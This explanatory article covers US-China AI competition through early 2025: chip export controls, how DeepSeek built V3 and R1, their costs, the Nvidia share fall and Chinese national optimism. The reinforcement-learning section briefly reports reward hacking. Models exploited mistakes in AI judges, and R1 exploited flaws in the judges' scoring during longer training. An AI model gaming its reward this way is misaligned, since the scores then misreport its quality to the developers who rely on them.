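# Competition between Chinese and US AI developers, and national optimism about technology in 2025

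## The developers, the chips and the public mood at the start of 2025

Chinese and American companies compete to build the most capable general-purpose AI models and to win users for them. This competition took its present form after the San Francisco company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. American companies led for the next two years, but Chinese companies narrowed the gap, and the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 brought the competition to the general public's attention. By then both governments treated AI as a matter of national standing. China had set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and the United States had restricted the sale of advanced chips to China.

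National tech optimism, the hopes about technology that people attach to their own country, rose and fell in both China and the United States while their AI developers competed. Commentators often credit it with influencing funding and policy.

### How developers make a model, and why chips are scarce

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, used to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. During training, the developer's software feeds the model a passage, compares its prediction with the actual next token, and slightly adjusts every parameter to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. A further round of training rewards good answers to questions and tasks. After that the parameters stay fixed, and running the model, called inference, means using them to produce text one token at a time.

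Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train and run a model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, operations. A top-end 2024 chip sustaining 400 trillion operations a second would need about 475 years to do this, and ten thousand of them working together would need about 17 days. Running the model takes only about two operations per parameter for each token, but the total grows with every user.

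The chips that do this work are graphics processing units (GPUs), most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. Their value depends on how fast they do arithmetic, on the fast memory mounted beside each processor, and on the speed of the links between chips, because thousands of them have to exchange results constantly during training. Few companies can make any of these parts. GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a 2024 report by the audit office of the US Congress, notes that a single production step can depend on a handful of suppliers in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The Dutch company ASML, for instance, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and it is not allowed to sell them to China. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese factories therefore print advanced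 chips in repeated passes on older machines, which spoils more of the chips and raises the cost of the rest.

A developer can keep a trained model's parameters on its own servers and charge for access, or it can publish them. Anyone with enough hardware can download, run and alter a published model, which is called open-weight. The developer gives up some fees but gains users. Rivals can also learn from a closed model through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

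### Ten developers and their money

| Developer | Main models | Chief sources of money, start of 2025 | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (US) | GPT, in ChatGPT | Microsoft and other investors; subscriptions | Closed |
| Google (US) | Gemini | Its own advertising and cloud revenue | Closed, apart from smaller models |
| Anthropic (US) | Claude | Amazon, Google and other investors; usage fees | Closed |
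| Meta (US) | Llama | Its own advertising revenue | Open |
| xAI (US) | Grok | Elon Musk and other investors | Mostly closed |
| DeepSeek (China) | V3, R1 | The hedge fund High-Flyer | Open |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen | Its own e-commerce and cloud revenue | Mostly open |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi | Alibaba, Tencent and other investors | Mostly closed |
| Zhipu, later Z.ai (China) | GLM | Outside investors | Mixed |
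| ByteDance (China) | Doubao | Its own revenue from apps such as Douyin and TikTok | Closed |

At the start of 2025 the line between open and closed did not follow the border. Meta published its weights and ByteDance did not.

The two industries also raised money in similar ways. Large technology companies paid for their models with profits from other businesses, while start-ups relied on investors, including those large companies. Caixin Global's *Chinese AI Startups Make Gains in Challenge to U.S.-based OpenAI* (2025) reported that start-ups were under pressure from the same kind of company that funded them, with ByteDance's assistant Doubao quickly taking a large share of Moonshot's market. Moonshot and Zhipu were among six start-ups, each worth over $1 billion, that Caixin Global called the "Six AI Tigers". Moonshot had raised $1 billion from Alibaba and others by the time it was a year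 old, according to The Information, a technology news outlet.

DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and answered to almost nobody outside it, so it fitted neither pattern. Its founder still held 81.6% of its Chinese operating company in August 2026, according to the data firm WireScreen (2026). State investment in the start-ups became conspicuous later. WireScreen traced 18.1% of Moonshot's Chinese company to government bodies, and China Daily named a Beijing municipal AI fund and the state-owned operator China Mobile among Moonshot's new shareholders.

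The two countries differed far more in scale than in structure. According to Chan's figures, Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. American export rules and a lack of capital therefore both left Chinese start-ups short of compute, and it is hard to say how much of their behaviour each explains.

### The export controls of 2022, 2023 and 2024

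The first broad US controls on chip exports to China took effect on 7 October 2022. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, required a licence to send China advanced AI chips and many of the tools for making them, and stated that most applicants should expect a refusal. The bureau cited weapons design, military planning, the surveillance of citizens, and China's announced intention to lead the world in AI by 2030.

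The rule reflected a change in American policy, which had been to stay a couple of chip generations ahead of competitors. In September 2022 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that this was not enough for the most basic technologies. JD Supra's *Export Controls on Chips to China* quotes him as saying that the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it exceeded both of two limits, one on arithmetic performance and one on the speed of its links to other chips. The arithmetic score multiplies trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers involved, and the limit was 4,800. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, Nvidia kept the A100's arithmetic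 performance and cut its link speed from 600 gigabytes a second to 400. It sold the modified chip in China as the A800, and offered the H800 as a substitute for its newer H100. DeepSeek used the H800 for its language models.

In October 2023 the bureau replaced the link-speed test. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, a data-centre chip now needed a full licence if it scored at least 4,800, or if it scored at least 1,600 and had a "performance density" (the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92. The lower limit stopped buyers from combining many slightly weaker chips, and the density test exempted old and inefficient ones. The rule covered 43 more countries and the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, but Chinese developers could still rent controlled chips from foreign cloud providers. Nvidia responded with the H20,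 a cut-down H100 that kept plenty of fast memory and so was better suited to running models than training them.

The third round, in December 2024, targeted the supply chain. In *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security announced controls on high-bandwidth memory and 24 types of chipmaking equipment, and added 140 companies and other bodies to a restricted list. The bureau also stated its purpose more bluntly than before, saying that the first of its two objectives was to slow China's development of advanced AI that could change warfare.

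*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study, reports that the controls did less harm before 2025 than Chinese developers had feared. Chinese companies had stockpiled chips, and Nvidia kept designing new ones that complied. Chan (2026) wrote that the controls slowed Chinese developers in the near term but also pushed China into a much larger effort to make its own chips. These judgements are consistent if the pressure grew as stockpiles aged and each new rule blocked another substitute.

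### China's plan, and a bad few years

China's AI ambitions predate the US export controls. In July 2017 the State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a national AI strategy, which scholars translated for DigiChina as *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017). China was to keep pace with the advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some AI technology by 2025, and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. The targets for the core AI industry in those years were 150 billion, 400 billion and 1 trillion yuan. The plan also listed high-end chips among China's weaknesses, five years before the first US export controls on them.

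Provinces and cities responded to the plan with research parks and subsidies. China's share of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, according to Singer and Sheehan. The plan cannot explain all of that increase, since half of 2017 had passed before its release.

By 2020, China's success in facial recognition had convinced many in the Communist Party that the country had largely caught up in AI. Singer and Sheehan argue that this belief led officials to think China could withstand a crackdown on its technology companies. Regulators halted the stock-market listing of the payments company Ant Group, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and opened an investigation of the ride-hailing company Didi just after it listed in New York. The government also nearly destroyed the for-profit tutoring industry.

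ChatGPT revealed that Chinese developers had fallen behind in the kind of AI that now mattered, at a time when China's economy was in trouble. Growth in 2022 was 3.1%, among the lowest rates in four decades. The property developer Evergrande had defaulted, Country Garden was in distress, and property investment fell by 10%. Youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023, after which the government stopped publishing the figure for a time. Foreign investment turned negative that year. Officials responded by relaxing their regulation of AI. A draft rule of April 2023 would have required AI developers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all training data and output. After scholars and companies objected, the July version was milder.

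### American confidence

There is less evidence about the American mood before 2025, and most of it is indirect. Officials spoke as if the US lead were secure and the task were to widen it. When the bureau announced the December 2024 controls, its head, Alan Estevez, said that earlier controls had already "hindered" China's ability to produce advanced chips and AI. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief from Stanford University's HAI institute, says that specialists had followed DeepSeek for some time, but that its success was unexpected in the wider American discussion.

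That confidence had some basis, though it was wrong to assume that the US lead would hold. Caixin Global reported in January 2025 that Chinese models had matched GPT-4 in various abilities by the middle of 2024. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, so even a favourable Chinese account implied a capability gap of more than a year.

### Three kinds of optimism and two questions of cause

"Optimism" here covers three things. Public attitudes to AI are how ordinary people expect it to help or harm them. Confidence in national standing is the belief that one's own country is ahead, or soon will be. Investor expectations are beliefs about what AI companies will earn, and share prices and funding rounds are better evidence of them than opinion polls.

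Different people hold these beliefs and respond to different news, so the beliefs don't form a single national mood. A worker can take pride in a national champion and still fear losing a job, and an investor can admire a model but doubt that anyone will pay for it, especially if its maker gives it away. Confidence in one group can even reduce confidence in another, as when official confidence in 2020 and 2021 led to the crackdown that frightened investors off. After ChatGPT, China's technological confidence sank, but investors put billions of dollars into start-ups that promised to catch up. In the first quarter of 2025, with the leadership's confidence restored, venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half from a year earlier, Singer and Sheehan report.

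One recurring claim about the period is that rivalry changes what developers build. Chan says that Chinese developers pursue efficiency largely out of necessity, for example with "mixture-of-experts" designs, which use only some of a model's parameters for each token. Others extend the argument to open weights. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) counted how often programmers made "forks", or their own working copies, of published language-model projects around major American policy announcements. The average number of weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States.

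The difference is real but small in absolute terms, and it is an association, because a popular model released in the same weeks could also produce it. Chinese policy had favoured openness long before the controls, and the 2017 plan lists open source among its basic principles. A start-up with little money also has reason to economise and to give its model away, even if no foreign government restricts its chips.

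The other claim is that mood changes what investors and governments do. Singer and Sheehan offer the most developed version for China, in which the party tightens control when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it feels weak. The pattern fits the years from 2017 to 2024, but those years contain only about three turns of the cycle, and confidence rose and fell with the economy throughout. Officials may have eased the rules in 2023 because China was behind in AI, or because growth was poor and many young people were out of work. In early 2025 the two diverged for the first time since 2017, with confidence rising while the economy stayed weak. What the government did next is therefore better evidence of how much mood affects policy than anything it had done before.

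## DeepSeek's R1 model, January 2025

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out its working, often thousands of tokens long, before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model in September 2024 with a preview of o1, but kept the weights and the full working private. DeepSeek published R1's weights under a licence that allows almost any use, let users read the working, and described its method in a paper. R1 roughly matched o1 in tests of mathematics and coding.

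DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3, its general-purpose model from December 2024. R1's low cost comes mostly from V3's design, and its skill at mathematics mostly from the further training.

### How V3 saves computation

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, because it has a mixture-of-experts design. Each token passes through 61 layers. In all but the first three, DeepSeek divided part of the layer into 257 small networks, called experts. One expert processes every token. A router scores the other 256 on how well they suit the token and uses the scores to pick eight more, and the layer adds up the nine experts' outputs.

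The usual rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per token for each parameter the model uses. V3 used 37 billion parameters for each of its 14.8 trillion training tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If it had used all its parameters for every token, the total would have been 18 times as high.

Designs of this kind can fail when the router sends most tokens to a few experts, which leaves the others barely trained and the chips that hold them idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek's engineers gave each expert an adjustable offset to its router score. After every training step, their software slightly lowered the offset for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones. The offset affected which experts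 the router picked, but not how much weight their results carried.

DeepSeek also used 8-bit numbers for most of the arithmetic in training V3, where developers had normally used 16-bit ones. 8-bit numbers take up half the memory, and chips can multiply them up to twice as fast, but they can represent at most 256 different values. If a large table of numbers shares one scale, a single extreme entry can make many others round to zero. DeepSeek therefore gave each small group of numbers its own scale, and added up intermediate results at higher precision after every 128 multiplications. It kept the most sensitive parts of the model, including the router, at 16 or 32 bits. In trial runs on two smaller models, the error from 8-bit training stayed within 0.25% of the error from 16-bit training.

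V3 also reduces memory use, which matters mainly when the model is running. As a model generates text, it keeps data about every earlier token, and this data takes up the chip's fast memory. V3 compresses the data with a technique DeepSeek calls multi-head latent attention. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) put V3's requirement at about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. For a text of 100,000 tokens, that is 7 gigabytes instead of 52. Reasoning models benefit especially because they generate so much text as they work through a problem.

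### Reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check

DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to turn V3 into a reasoning model. The model attempts a problem many times, software scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, trained this way without worked examples. A correct final answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0, with a separate reward for putting the working and the answer in the right format. A program could check mathematical answers against a reference and run code against test cases. The researchers did not use another AI model to judge these answers, because over a long training run the model being trained tends to exploit the judge's mistakes.

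A reward alone doesn't show whether an answer was better than expected, since a correct answer to an easy question is no great achievement. The standard method, proximal policy optimisation, estimates the expected reward with a second model that is usually about as large as the first. DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), needs no second model. It samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each one with the group's average. If the *i*-th answer out of *G* has reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

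*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*₁, …, *r*_G)) / std(*r*₁, …, *r*_G)

where "std" is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread around their mean.

Suppose the model gives four answers with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5. Every reward differs from the mean by 0.5, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The first and fourth answers have an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and the second and third have (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the correct answers and lowers it for those in the wrong ones.

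If only one of the four answers were correct, its advantage would be about +1.73 and each wrong answer's would be −0.58, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all four were correct, or all four wrong, no answer's score would differ from the mean and the model would learn nothing from the group. The method therefore needs questions the model can sometimes solve. DeepSeek also capped how much a single step could change the probabilities, and penalised the model for moving too far from a recent copy of itself.

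DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 answers per question. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The answers also grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. Part of the late improvement came from a change at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer and accuracy jumped.

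R1-Zero's written reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To produce R1, the researchers went back to the V3 base model and trained it on several thousand examples of readable reasoning, then repeated the reinforcement learning with an extra reward for staying in one language. They used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 samples of correct reasoning, added 200,000 samples of writing, translation and other tasks, and trained the base model on all of them. A last round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless answers, as judged by AI models. The researchers used these rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps because longer training led R1 to exploit flaws in the judges' scoring.

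R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, against 79.2% for o1 and 39.2% for the ordinary version of V3. On a test of graduate-level science questions, it scored 71.5% to o1's 75.7%. It was much weaker than o1 at recalling obscure facts, scoring 30.1% to o1's 47.0%. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's own publications because the model was difficult to access from mainland China.

### What the $5.6 million covers

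The famous figure of $5.576 million for DeepSeek's costs refers to V3, and DeepSeek published it almost a month before R1 came out. The main training run took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. Extending the length of text the model could handle took another 119,000, and final tuning took 5,000. The figure assumes a rent of $2 an hour for the total of 2.788 million chip-hours.

The number of hours is believable. On 2,048 chips, the main run would have lasted 54 days. To do 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations in that time, each chip would have had to perform about 340 trillion a second, roughly a third of the H800's rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic.

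DeepSeek disclosed the cost of the R1 stage only in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). Training R1-Zero took 101,000 chip-hours, preparing training samples took 5,000, and training R1 itself took 41,000. At $2 an hour, the total was $294,000. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, and the two stages together cost about $5.9 million, though some news reports presented the $294,000 as the whole cost of R1.

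Both figures cover only the final runs. DeepSeek stated that the V3 figure excludes earlier research and trial experiments, and the R1 figure also excludes tests on a smaller model. Neither figure includes salaries or the cost of buying the chips, since DeepSeek owned its cluster and used rental prices only to estimate the cost of the runs. At around $30,000 each, 2,048 H800s would cost about $60 million, excluding networking equipment and buildings. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware over its history.

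The $5.6 million can be compared with the cost of another single training run. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that month that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from mid-2024, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. V3 was several times cheaper, but it came out half a year later, and the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling quickly throughout the industry. Many people made a less fair comparison, with the tens of billions of dollars that American companies were spending on data centres, which serve hundreds of millions of users and train many models.

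### R1 and the American models of early 2025

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the training compute of AI models and combines their results on many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch's figures for R1 and the American models released closest to it in time are as follows.

| Model | Release | Type | Training compute (operations) | Compared with R1 | Score (range of uncertainty) |
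|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | Reasoning | Unknown | Unknown | 142.3 (140.0–143.9) |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | Non-reasoning | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 0.85 times | 136.5 (132.4–138.3) |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | Reasoning | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 1 | 139.3 (136.9–141.2) |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | Non-reasoning | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 88 times | 138.7 (135.4–140.1) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | Reasoning optional | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 8 times | 141.6 (139.0–143.7) |
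| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | Non-reasoning | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 95 times | 137.2 (133.7–139.2) |

Grok 3 thus used roughly 90 times as much training compute as R1 and got about the same score. This ratio exaggerates DeepSeek's efficiency, because a reasoning model does a larger share of its work after training, and training compute doesn't include that work. The worked mathematics answers in R1's training data averaged about 6,100 tokens. A model does about 15 times as much calculation to write an answer of that length as to write one of 400 tokens. The index also draws heavily on tests in mathematics, science and coding, where working through a problem at length helps most. Epoch AI found that the best scores began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

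V3 is a fairer comparison for Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, because it doesn't write out long working by default. The difference in compute is even larger, at over 100 times, and V3 trails them by 2.2 and 0.7 points respectively. This comparison is also flawed, because DeepSeek had used an early R1 model to improve V3's reasoning during final tuning. It still suggests that xAI and OpenAI gained little from their much larger training runs, at least on these tests. However, their larger models had more room for factual knowledge and could also serve as a starting point for stronger reasoning models later.

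Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the most useful American comparison, because it could also reason at length. Anthropic released it a month after R1, using about eight times as much compute, and it scored 2.3 points higher. An eightfold difference is still impressive, but it is far smaller than the one people inferred from Grok 3. These scores come from the version of Epoch AI's index that predates its November 2026 change in method.

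### Did the chip controls make DeepSeek efficient?

Many commentators concluded that the American export controls had backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to use limited hardware more efficiently. DeepSeek's account supports part of this. Zhao and colleagues, including DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, describe how they worked around the H800's slower links, which carry 400 gigabytes a second between chips in the same server, compared with 900 on the H100. DeepSeek therefore avoided tensor parallelism, a common technique that splits each calculation among several chips, which must then exchange partial results at every layer. Its engineers instead distributed whole layers and experts among the chips, and wrote software that let a chip calculate with one batch of data while it exchanged another. They set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 for moving data.

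Export controls also limited the size of DeepSeek's chip cluster. The company's network design could connect 16,384 chips, but it installed just over 2,000, "due to policy and regulatory constraints". A developer with eight times as many chips might well have trained a larger model or run more experiments.

DeepSeek's largest savings are less closely linked to the export controls. Google researchers had developed mixture-of-experts language models years earlier, and the French company Mistral, which faced no restrictions on buying chips, released one in December 2023. Compressing the data about earlier tokens saves memory, but the H800 had as much memory as the H100. The rounding problem that complicated 8-bit training affected both chips.

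DeepSeek also had V3's router send each token to experts on at most four of the eight servers that held them. It did this to reduce traffic on the network between servers, which was about four times slower than the links inside them. The rule is often cited as an adaptation to the H800, but it would have been at least as useful with the H100, whose faster links inside servers would have widened the difference to about nine to one.

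DeepSeek had already used the expert design and the compressed memory in V2, which it released in May 2024, but it trained V2 on H800s too, so V2 doesn't show that it would have developed them without the controls. Better evidence comes from its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, which was economising before October 2022, while it could still legally buy the best chips. In 2021 High-Flyer built a cluster of about 10,000 A100 chips, and chose a cheaper version with slower connections. Its engineers made up much of the difference with software, and DeepSeek later reported that the cluster had cost about half as much as Nvidia's standard system.

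In July 2024, Liang told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr that DeepSeek had never been short of money and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips. He estimated that Chinese developers needed up to four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result, because their model designs and training methods were about half as efficient, as was their use of data. He saw DeepSeek's work on efficiency as an attempt to close that gap.

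Epoch AI argues more generally that developers with little compute can compensate by using it more efficiently, and gives DeepSeek as an example. A shortage of compute gives developers a reason to try this, but it does not explain why DeepSeek succeeded first. Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu faced the same export controls, and none of them had released an open model as strong as R1 by January 2025. DeepSeek had an experienced engineering team and an owner who didn't need quick revenue, neither of which resulted from the export controls.

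Distillation may also explain part of Chinese models' competitiveness, according to Time. In late January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. Guo and colleagues deny deliberately using text generated by OpenAI's models in the last phase of V3's basic training. They acknowledge that the web pages they collected contained a significant number of answers written by those models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly.

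This could have improved V3 without making the reinforcement learning any less effective. Other laboratories have since reproduced the effect. In *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Gibney, 2025), Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who reviewed the *Nature* paper, said that the evidence for "pure reinforcement learning" was by then fairly clear.

The controls therefore seem to have changed how DeepSeek arranged its calculations and how many chips it used, but they probably had less effect on the design choices that saved the most compute.

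### The market fall of 27 January

On Monday 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release, Nvidia's shares fell by 17%. The company lost about $590 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company to that date. Shares in Broadcom, which also designs AI chips, fell by 17%, and an index of semiconductor shares fell by 9%. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite lost 3.1% and the broader S&P 500 lost 1.5%. Shares in power companies that expected to supply data centres also fell, including Constellation Energy by 21% and Vistra by 28%.

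The usual explanation is that investors began to expect AI companies to need fewer chips. If DeepSeek could train a leading model for under $6 million, the huge orders behind Nvidia's share price might not last. The losses fit this explanation. Shares in companies that sold chips and electricity to AI developers fell hardest, while Microsoft fell 2% and Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell 4%. Meta, which stood to gain from cheaper AI, rose 2%. If investors had mainly feared that American developers were losing to China, the developers' shares should have done worse.

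The timing is harder to explain, because DeepSeek had published the cost of V3 in December and the R1 paper a week before share prices fell. Over the weekend, many more people heard of the company. Its app passed ChatGPT to become the top free app in Apple's US store, and coverage spread from specialist publications to the general news. Investors may have been reacting to one another's attention as much as to any new fact about the model.

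Nvidia's high share price probably made the fall larger. The shares had almost tripled in value during 2024, so even a small doubt about future orders could lower the price sharply. President Trump's threat of tariffs on imported chips, which some commentators blamed for the fall, came in a speech that evening, after trading had closed.

Others thought investors had drawn the wrong conclusion. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, cited the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase total use of it. Nvidia pointed out that reasoning models need large numbers of chips to answer questions. Both companies also had an interest in making this argument. Nvidia's shares rose 9% on Tuesday, which suggests that many investors found Monday's reaction excessive, though more than half of the loss remained.

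### American reactions

Some Americans saw R1 as a national challenge even before the markets opened. On 26 January the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called it AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 shocked the United States into spending more on science. The comparison suited people who wanted more support for American AI, including investors like Andreessen. Trump was less alarmed. In the speech on 27 January he called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry, but said a cheaper method could be good because American companies could use it too. He had announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres, six days earlier, so R1 cannot have prompted it.

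Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called R1 impressive for its price and promised to bring forward some of his company's releases. OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, on 31 January and made a limited version free to use. It had announced the model in December and already planned to release it in January, so competition may have affected the terms of the release more than the date.

Both sides of the existing debate over export controls found support in R1. Critics argued that the controls had failed, since a Chinese company had come close to the best American models despite them. Amodei argued in an essay on 29 January that the controls now mattered more, because DeepSeek's talent was no longer in doubt and access to chips was its main constraint. The AI Futures Project, a group of American forecasters, later took a similar position, writing that DeepSeek had impressed them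 but that the outcome of the competition "all comes down to compute".

R1 is weak evidence for the critics' claim, because DeepSeek had trained V3 on chips that Nvidia could legally sell in China until October 2023. R1's success showed that the original limits had been loose, but it was too early to judge the effect of the stricter ones.

On 29 January, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban the import and export of AI technology between the United States and China, and to stop Americans from doing AI research with Chinese companies. He cited DeepSeek as a reason. American programmers were downloading R1 in large numbers that week. The bill did not become law.

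## China's surge of national confidence and the money that followed

In China, much of the excitement over R1 was about the country's fortunes. On 26 January 2025, three days before the Lunar New Year, the game designer Feng Ji wrote on Weibo that DeepSeek might be an achievement on the level of "national destiny", or *guoyun*. The phrase spread within days. Feng had made *Black Myth: Wukong*, a 2024 game inspired by a classical Chinese novel, and the game's worldwide success was already a source of national pride.

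### A sign of national destiny

*Guoyun* combines the characters for "state" and "fortune". *DeepSeek and Destiny*, an essay by Afra for the newsletter ChinaTalk, traces the idea to a traditional cosmology that tied the fate of dynasties to patterns in the heavens. More recently, people had encountered the word mainly in costume dramas, though officials also used it without its astrological meaning. In 2018, Xi Jinping told members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences that reform affects national destiny, and that science and technology needed it most.

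Business leaders and the press took up Feng's theme. Zhou Hongyi, chairman of the security company Qihoo 360, described DeepSeek as a key member of a Chinese "AI Avengers" team facing the United States. The press treated American alarm as a reason for Chinese confidence. One outlet asked in a headline whether DeepSeek, which had triggered a fall in American share prices, could really change the nation's destiny.

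Other successes came in the same week. On 28 January, 16 humanoid robots from the Hangzhou company Unitree performed a folk dance with human dancers at the Spring Festival Gala, the state broadcaster's New Year show. The next day, *Ne Zha 2*, an animated film about a rebellious boy from Chinese mythology, opened. Within three weeks it overtook Pixar's *Inside Out 2* as the highest-grossing animated film ever. It sold nearly all its tickets in China, and Afra notes that patriotic spending helped, so the record is weak evidence of its appeal abroad. Neither success involved DeepSeek, but most of the country was on holiday and following the same news.

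On New Year's Eve, a fake reply to Feng began to circulate under the name of DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. It described DeepSeek's work as adding a few screws to the edifice of Chinese language models, and said the real national destiny lay in "a group of stubborn fools using code as bricks". Many people shared it as genuine, though Liang had made no public comment. Its popularity shows what people wanted to hear from a national hero. Afra points out that the reply was modest and contained none of the aggressive nationalism that Chinese diplomats had become known for.

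Much of the talk was also playful. Chinese users' favourite way to use DeepSeek was to have it read their horoscopes, and feng shui masters travelled to Liang's family home in Guangdong to study its position. A count of posts about *guoyun* would therefore overstate how many people seriously believed in it.

### The century of humiliation and the Industrial Party

The mood drew on a version of history that Chinese children learn at school. Between the First Opium War, which began in 1839, and the founding of the People's Republic in 1949, foreign powers repeatedly defeated China and took territory and trading rights. Chinese people call this period the century of humiliation, and many blame it on technological backwardness. Afra argues that Chinese textbooks present later achievements, including Qian Xuesen's missiles and Yuan Longping's high-yielding hybrid rice, as steps in the country's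 recovery. People who have learned history this way can easily see American chip controls as another attempt to hold China down, and a strong Chinese AI model as an answer.

This history may also help explain why DeepSeek's decision to publish its weights was so popular. Afra quotes the technology writer Kevin Xu, who says Chinese engineers are thrilled when foreign companies use their free software, because they know of the accusation that China only copies. Such pride could lead a developer to publish its work even if it had plenty of chips and money. But Xu is describing engineers in general, so his account is not direct evidence of Liang's motives.

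The so-called Industrial Party holds the strongest form of this faith in technology. It is an informal group of engineers, programmers and other patriots who believe that industrial and technical strength decides a nation's fate. One of its best-known works is *Illumine Lingao*, a novel that many authors have written together online. In it, modern Chinese engineers travel back to the last years of the Ming dynasty with industrial equipment, industrialise parts of southern China and set out to dominate the world. Afra acknowledges that many people in Chinese technology have never heard of the book or find it embarrassing.

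It is less clear how far the optimism reached beyond these circles. Afra suggests that *guoyun* comforted ordinary people after the long Covid lockdowns, but bases this on personal experience and social media. A reader living in China commented on the essay that they had seen only very limited signs of greater optimism. The discussion also covered the historian Xu Jilin's view that young Chinese people care more about daily life than grand theories.

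Official figures partly support the doubters. The National Bureau of Statistics' consumer confidence index was above 120 in early 2022, but stood at 87.5 in January 2025, 88.4 in February and 87.5 in March. Readings below 100 mean that pessimists outnumber optimists. The index covers jobs, incomes and spending, so it doesn't measure national pride, but the readings suggest that any such pride did little for people's confidence in their own prospects.

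### The share rally

Investors responded more strongly than consumers. According to KrASIA's *China's AI moment?*, the Hang Seng Tech Index, which tracks technology companies listed in Hong Kong, rose 28.5% between R1's release and 5 March. Alibaba gained more than 60% over the following weeks and Tencent more than 33%. On 5 February Deutsche Bank called DeepSeek China's "Sputnik moment" and predicted that Chinese shares would stop trading at a discount to foreign ones. Marc Andreessen had used the same comparison ten days earlier as a warning to Americans.

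The broader Hang Seng Index rose by 20.5% over the same period. Its closing levels show when the gains came.

| Date (2025) | Hang Seng Index at close | Change since 17 January | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 January | 19,584 | – | Last trading day before R1's release |
| 28 January | 20,225 | +3.3% | Last trading day before the holiday |
| 13 February | 21,814 | +11.4% | Last trading day before news of Xi's meeting |
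| 14 February | 22,620 | +15.5% | Reuters reports that Xi will meet entrepreneurs |
| 5 March | 23,594 | +20.5% | China's legislature opens its annual session |
| 7 April | 19,828 | +1.2% | Markets react to new American and Chinese tariffs |

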